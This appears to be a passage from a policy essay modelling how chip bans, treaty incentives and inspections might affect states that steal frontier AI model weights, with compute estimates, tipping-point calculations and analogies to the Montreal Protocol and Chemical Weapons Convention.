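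Serving many users takes far more chips. Suppose the model uses 100 billion of its weights for each token, which requires 2 × 10¹¹ operations. An H100 running at a tenth of its peak speed performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second, enough for 500 tokens. If an AI agent (a model working through a task on its own) produces 50 tokens a second, one H100 can support ten agents.

| Use of the stolen model | Tokens per second | H100-equivalents needed |
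|---|---|---|
| 200 agents working around the clock | 10,000 | About 20 |
| A research effort with 100,000 agents | 5 million | About 10,000 |
| 10 million workers using a million tokens a day each | 116 million | About 230,000 |

In October 2025 Google said it was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 500 million a second. At the same rate per chip, this work would take a million H100s. Google probably needed far fewer, since it used smaller models for much of it and its count includes text the models only read. Public information on inference is poor, and in 2025 Barnett and Scher listed trends in its cost among the questions that still needed research. The estimates in the table could easily be several times too high or too low, but the last use listed would still need thousands of times as many chips as the first.

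A chip ban therefore limits wide use of a stolen model much more than it limits a few dangerous uses. Two hundred agents would be too few to run a country's tax offices and hospitals, but enough to search other countries' software for flaws day and night. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes how AI lets attackers move faster and hit more targets with fewer resources.

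The strictest proposed agreement would not reliably prevent this either. The MIRI draft requires inspection of groups of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. Sixteen H100s with 80 gigabytes each have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which is too little for the full 2,000-gigabyte file but enough for the compressed 1,000-gigabyte version. A state could therefore run the compressed version without exceeding the limit. The limit does much more to stop the training of new models.

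### Adding theft to the example

The example with 21 countries can include a stolen model. Let s be what a country gains by staying out and using the model as it likes. If n of the other 20 countries have joined, joining is at least as good as staying out when

1 − 4 + 0.5n ≥ 0.5(20 − n) + s,

which simplifies to n ≥ 13 + s. Each unit of s raises the tipping point by one member. A payment to each member lowers it again by the same amount.

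| Gain from staying out (s) | Tipping point | Tipping point with a payment of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 11 |
| 2 | 15 | 13 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 7 | 20 | 18 |
| 8 | None | 19 |
| 10 | None | None |

Above 7, the country stays out even if everyone else has joined, unless members offer it something more.

The chip ban can itself lower s. Suppose all 20 other countries have joined, so the last outsider loses all its trade, worth 10, half from model access and half from chips and cloud services. If the outsider had enough chips to replace all the lost access with the stolen model, s would be 5 and it would gain only 2 by joining. If it had enough chips to replace only a fifth of the access, s would be 1 and it would gain 6. A military advantage worth another 3 would keep it out in the first case but not in the second.

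A state that only hopes to steal a model gives up an uncertain gain if joining means abandoning the attempt. With a 50 per cent chance of obtaining a model worth 8, its expected gain is 4 and the tipping point is 17. If better security cuts the chance to 10 per cent, the expected gain falls to 0.8 and the tipping point to 14. Developers' spending on protecting weights could therefore also make a trade ban more effective.

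### What staying out is worth

A stolen model loses value quickly in an open race. Chinese developers are about seven months behind, so a stolen American model would be no better than the best Chinese ones after roughly that time. If s starts at 9 and falls by 1 a month, the last outsider would prefer to join after a little over two months. But if members had stopped developing better models, s could stay at 9.

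Some uses of the model would lose value even then. Members would still have their own copies and could use them to find and repair the software flaws the thief was looking for. Free models also reduce a thief's advantage over everyone else. Researchers say China's open-weight models are narrowing its gap with the United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026).

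A state that has stolen weights can also keep training the model, which has the opposite effect. Ten thousand H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the most the MIRI draft would allow, in about 28 hours. A state with that many chips could train its stolen model by that amount almost every day, while members left theirs unchanged.

If members saw an outside state catching up, the agreement might collapse. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers an agreement among China and the NATO countries, and argues that members should be free to withdraw if an outsider gets enough chips to catch up with them. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China agreed to stop but did not enforce the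 limits elsewhere, the next closest country would probably catch up within a couple of years. If that country had stolen weights, it would start at the frontier and mainly need chips to go beyond it.

Governments may also want a stolen model because they fear what rivals will do with their own models. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). Chen did not claim that anyone had used them against China.

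How s changes as membership grows depends on why the government wants the model. If it wants protection against countries that have accepted no limits, s falls as those countries join. If s is 0.3 for each country still outside, the tipping point is 15, and the stolen model adds nothing once every other country has joined. If the government instead wants an advantage over countries that have accepted limits, s rises with membership. At 0.3 for each member, the tipping point is 19. At 0.4, the country never joins, because s reaches 8 when all the others are in.

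The military value of a stolen model can also be much greater than the value of trade. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the codes that protect data, according to Faisal. The agency says adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read once they can. A government that expected a stolen model to decrypt years of a rival's secret messages might not give the model up for any number of chips. It would need the model for this only until it had the decryption method, so keeping a copy would matter less afterwards.

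### South Korea and the chemical weapons holdouts

South Korea had almost no strategic reason to stay out of the Montreal Protocol, because CFCs gave it no power over its neighbours, and staying out put its electronics exports at risk.

A chip ban would not stop a state with stolen weights from exporting cars and clothes, so its position would differ from South Korea's even if the two had similar economies. Its exporters might complain that foreign competitors had better AI, but they would not suddenly lose their customers.

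The states that stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention resemble the hardest AI cases more closely. Israel has accepted the loss of Schedule 2 trade since 2000 for security reasons, and Syria gave up its declared stockpile only under threat of air strikes. Egypt uses its refusal to join as leverage over Israel's nuclear policy, and a government could keep a stolen model for a similar reason.

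North Korea is already under sanctions, and joining an AI agreement would not lift them. It has little industry that would use AI widely, and it might want only a few hundred AI agents. A chip ban could keep its projects small but would give it almost no reason to join.

China is probably the most capable potential thief, and a chip ban would affect it less than any other outsider. At its expected 2026 output, Huawei would make enough chips for the research effort in the table about every four days. Running the model for hundreds of millions of Chinese workers would be much harder. A chip shortage might give China an economic reason to join, but it would not stop China from using a stolen model for research or military work in the meantime.

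A ban has its best chance with countries between these extremes. One example would be a fairly rich state with good hackers, a growing AI industry, no chip factories and no enemy it expects to fight. It might steal a model to avoid paying for one or to help its own companies catch up. But most of what it wanted would require tens of thousands of chips, which it could get only by joining.

### Joining and keeping a copy

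The same state could join, buy the chips and keep the stolen weights in secret. Governments have kept similar secrets after joining other treaties. Libya and Syria both kept undeclared chemical stocks after joining the Convention. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Soviet Union developed biological weapons while party to the treaty banning them, until defectors exposed the programme. Iran was a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty when it began secret nuclear work, which an opposition group revealed in 2002.

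Secrecy can make joining more attractive, but it would bring in a member that the other members could not trust. Suppose s is 8, which would normally keep a country out for good. If the country could join and still get half of that value from a hidden copy, it would lose only 4 by joining, and the tipping point would be 17.

Members might still prefer to have the country inside the treaty. An outsider could run the stolen model on every chip it owned, while a member would have to open its large computing sites to inspectors and could use the model freely only on the few chips it managed to hide. But if the inspections were poor, members would be selling the country the chips it needed to run the stolen model. The trade ban would apply only to non-parties, so members would need a separate rule to stop those sales.

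A government that had deleted every copy of the weights could not prove it, so even honest states would remain under suspicion. OPCW inspectors can watch workers destroy a tonne of mustard gas and subtract it from the declared stock, but inspectors who watched officials delete a file would learn nothing about copies elsewhere.

An agreement could avoid relying on such proof by checking chips instead of files. Scher and colleagues propose finding chips through sales records, power use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. At the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger data centre, 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 21 megawatts, which is difficult to hide from a country's electricity company, while 20 would draw about 42 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building can supply.

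This method works less well as time passes. A state with a stolen model could use the model's answers to train a smaller one that needed fewer chips, and better software could get more out of each chip. Members would have to keep lowering the inspection limit, and each reduction would subject more universities and companies with nothing to hide to inspection.

Inspectors could also look for the stolen model at declared sites. Its developer could give them a short code calculated from the weights, which they would check against the files on the servers. An exact copy would match, but changing even one weight would produce a different code. Inspectors would then have to compare how the two models behaved, which is much less certain. The developer might also be reluctant to help, because inspectors who knew the model well enough to recognise it could reveal some of its secrets.

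### Would a ban encourage theft?

A ban on model access alone would probably give a non-member more reason to steal weights. Suppose access is worth 3 to a country, and a stolen copy is worth 5 if the country has enough chips to run it. Theft then adds 2 while access is open, but 5 once members close it. If members also withhold chips, so that the country gets only a fifth of the copy's value, theft adds only 1. Members should therefore restrict chips before they restrict access, or at least at the same time.

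The copying of American models through distillation gives this worry some support. In September 2026 three American security agencies said that six Chinese AI companies had extracted abilities from American models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China, but this did not end the copying. The companies might have copied the models anyway, because distillation is cheaper than original research. The case also concerns misuse of access, which members can make harder, and is little evidence of whether a state that was cut off would turn to stealing weights.

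The period before a ban begins would be the most dangerous. A government that expected to lose access to members' models, and thought they would remain the world's best for years, would have an unusually strong reason to steal one while it could still buy chips. Long notice of the ban would give it more time to steal a model and buy chips. Developers would therefore need to protect their weights before negotiations became serious, but the leading companies are not ready, because their security is at about level 3.

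A halt in development would make it easier to protect weights from theft. According to Mehta, Rosen told the *Financial Times* that stronger security would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and letting fewer employees see sensitive information. These measures could slow the development of new models, which is a serious disadvantage in a race but much less of one for a company that has agreed to stop.

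Inspections could make weights easier to steal. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification might leak sensitive information, and an inspector with access to a data centre could also be a spy. Even so, inspections may be safer than having no agreement. Barnett and Scher describe a world in which countries restrain each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. This would require security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see and disrupt one another's work. Those governments might well be able to steal the weights too.

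### What members could add

Members could offer countries that join more than restored trade. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps its members with nuclear energy and the OPCW helps its members with peaceful chemistry. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could similarly share safe uses of AI. In the example, adding a benefit worth 2 would bring in a country that gains up to 9 from staying out, instead of up to 7.

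Offering a state that has stolen weights a reward for joining could encourage others to steal. Members could reduce this risk by offering the same chips and help to every country that accepts the limits, whether or not they suspect it of theft. The Multilateral Fund is a partial precedent, because developing countries did not have to do anything forbidden to qualify for it. Some did, however, build new factories to claim more.

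The benefits would also have to last. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work and intrusive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. Wasil and colleagues report that Iran kept to the deal for a time and then began to abandon it. A government asked to give up a stolen model would remember this. It could not easily steal the model again, and it might be able to keep a copy as insurance.

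Members could also exempt outsiders from the ban if they comply with the agreement's rules, as the Montreal Protocol did. A state could then stay outside the agreement, open its large computing sites to inspectors and still buy chips. This might suit a government that did not want to sign a treaty led by the United States and China, or that feared joining would force it to admit a theft. It would not help with a state like Israel, which may object more to inspections than to membership.

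A promise not to punish past theft could help as well. If a state had to admit the theft before it could join, it would probably hide its copy of the weights or stay out. Members could instead give every new member a few months to declare the models it held, without asking where they came from. The developer of the stolen model would receive no compensation, and some members would think this unjust, but inspectors would know which models to look for.

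Rented computing power may be the safest thing to offer a state suspected of stealing weights. Members can switch off a rented service within hours, whereas chips they have sold stay in the buyer's country if the agreement breaks down. Members could keep the rented chips in their own data centres, or in a neutral country, and let inspectors check what ran on them. Renting would be almost useless for running the stolen model in secret, but a state that wanted AI for its hospitals and businesses would lose little by accepting it. A refusal would therefore give members some idea of what the state was planning.
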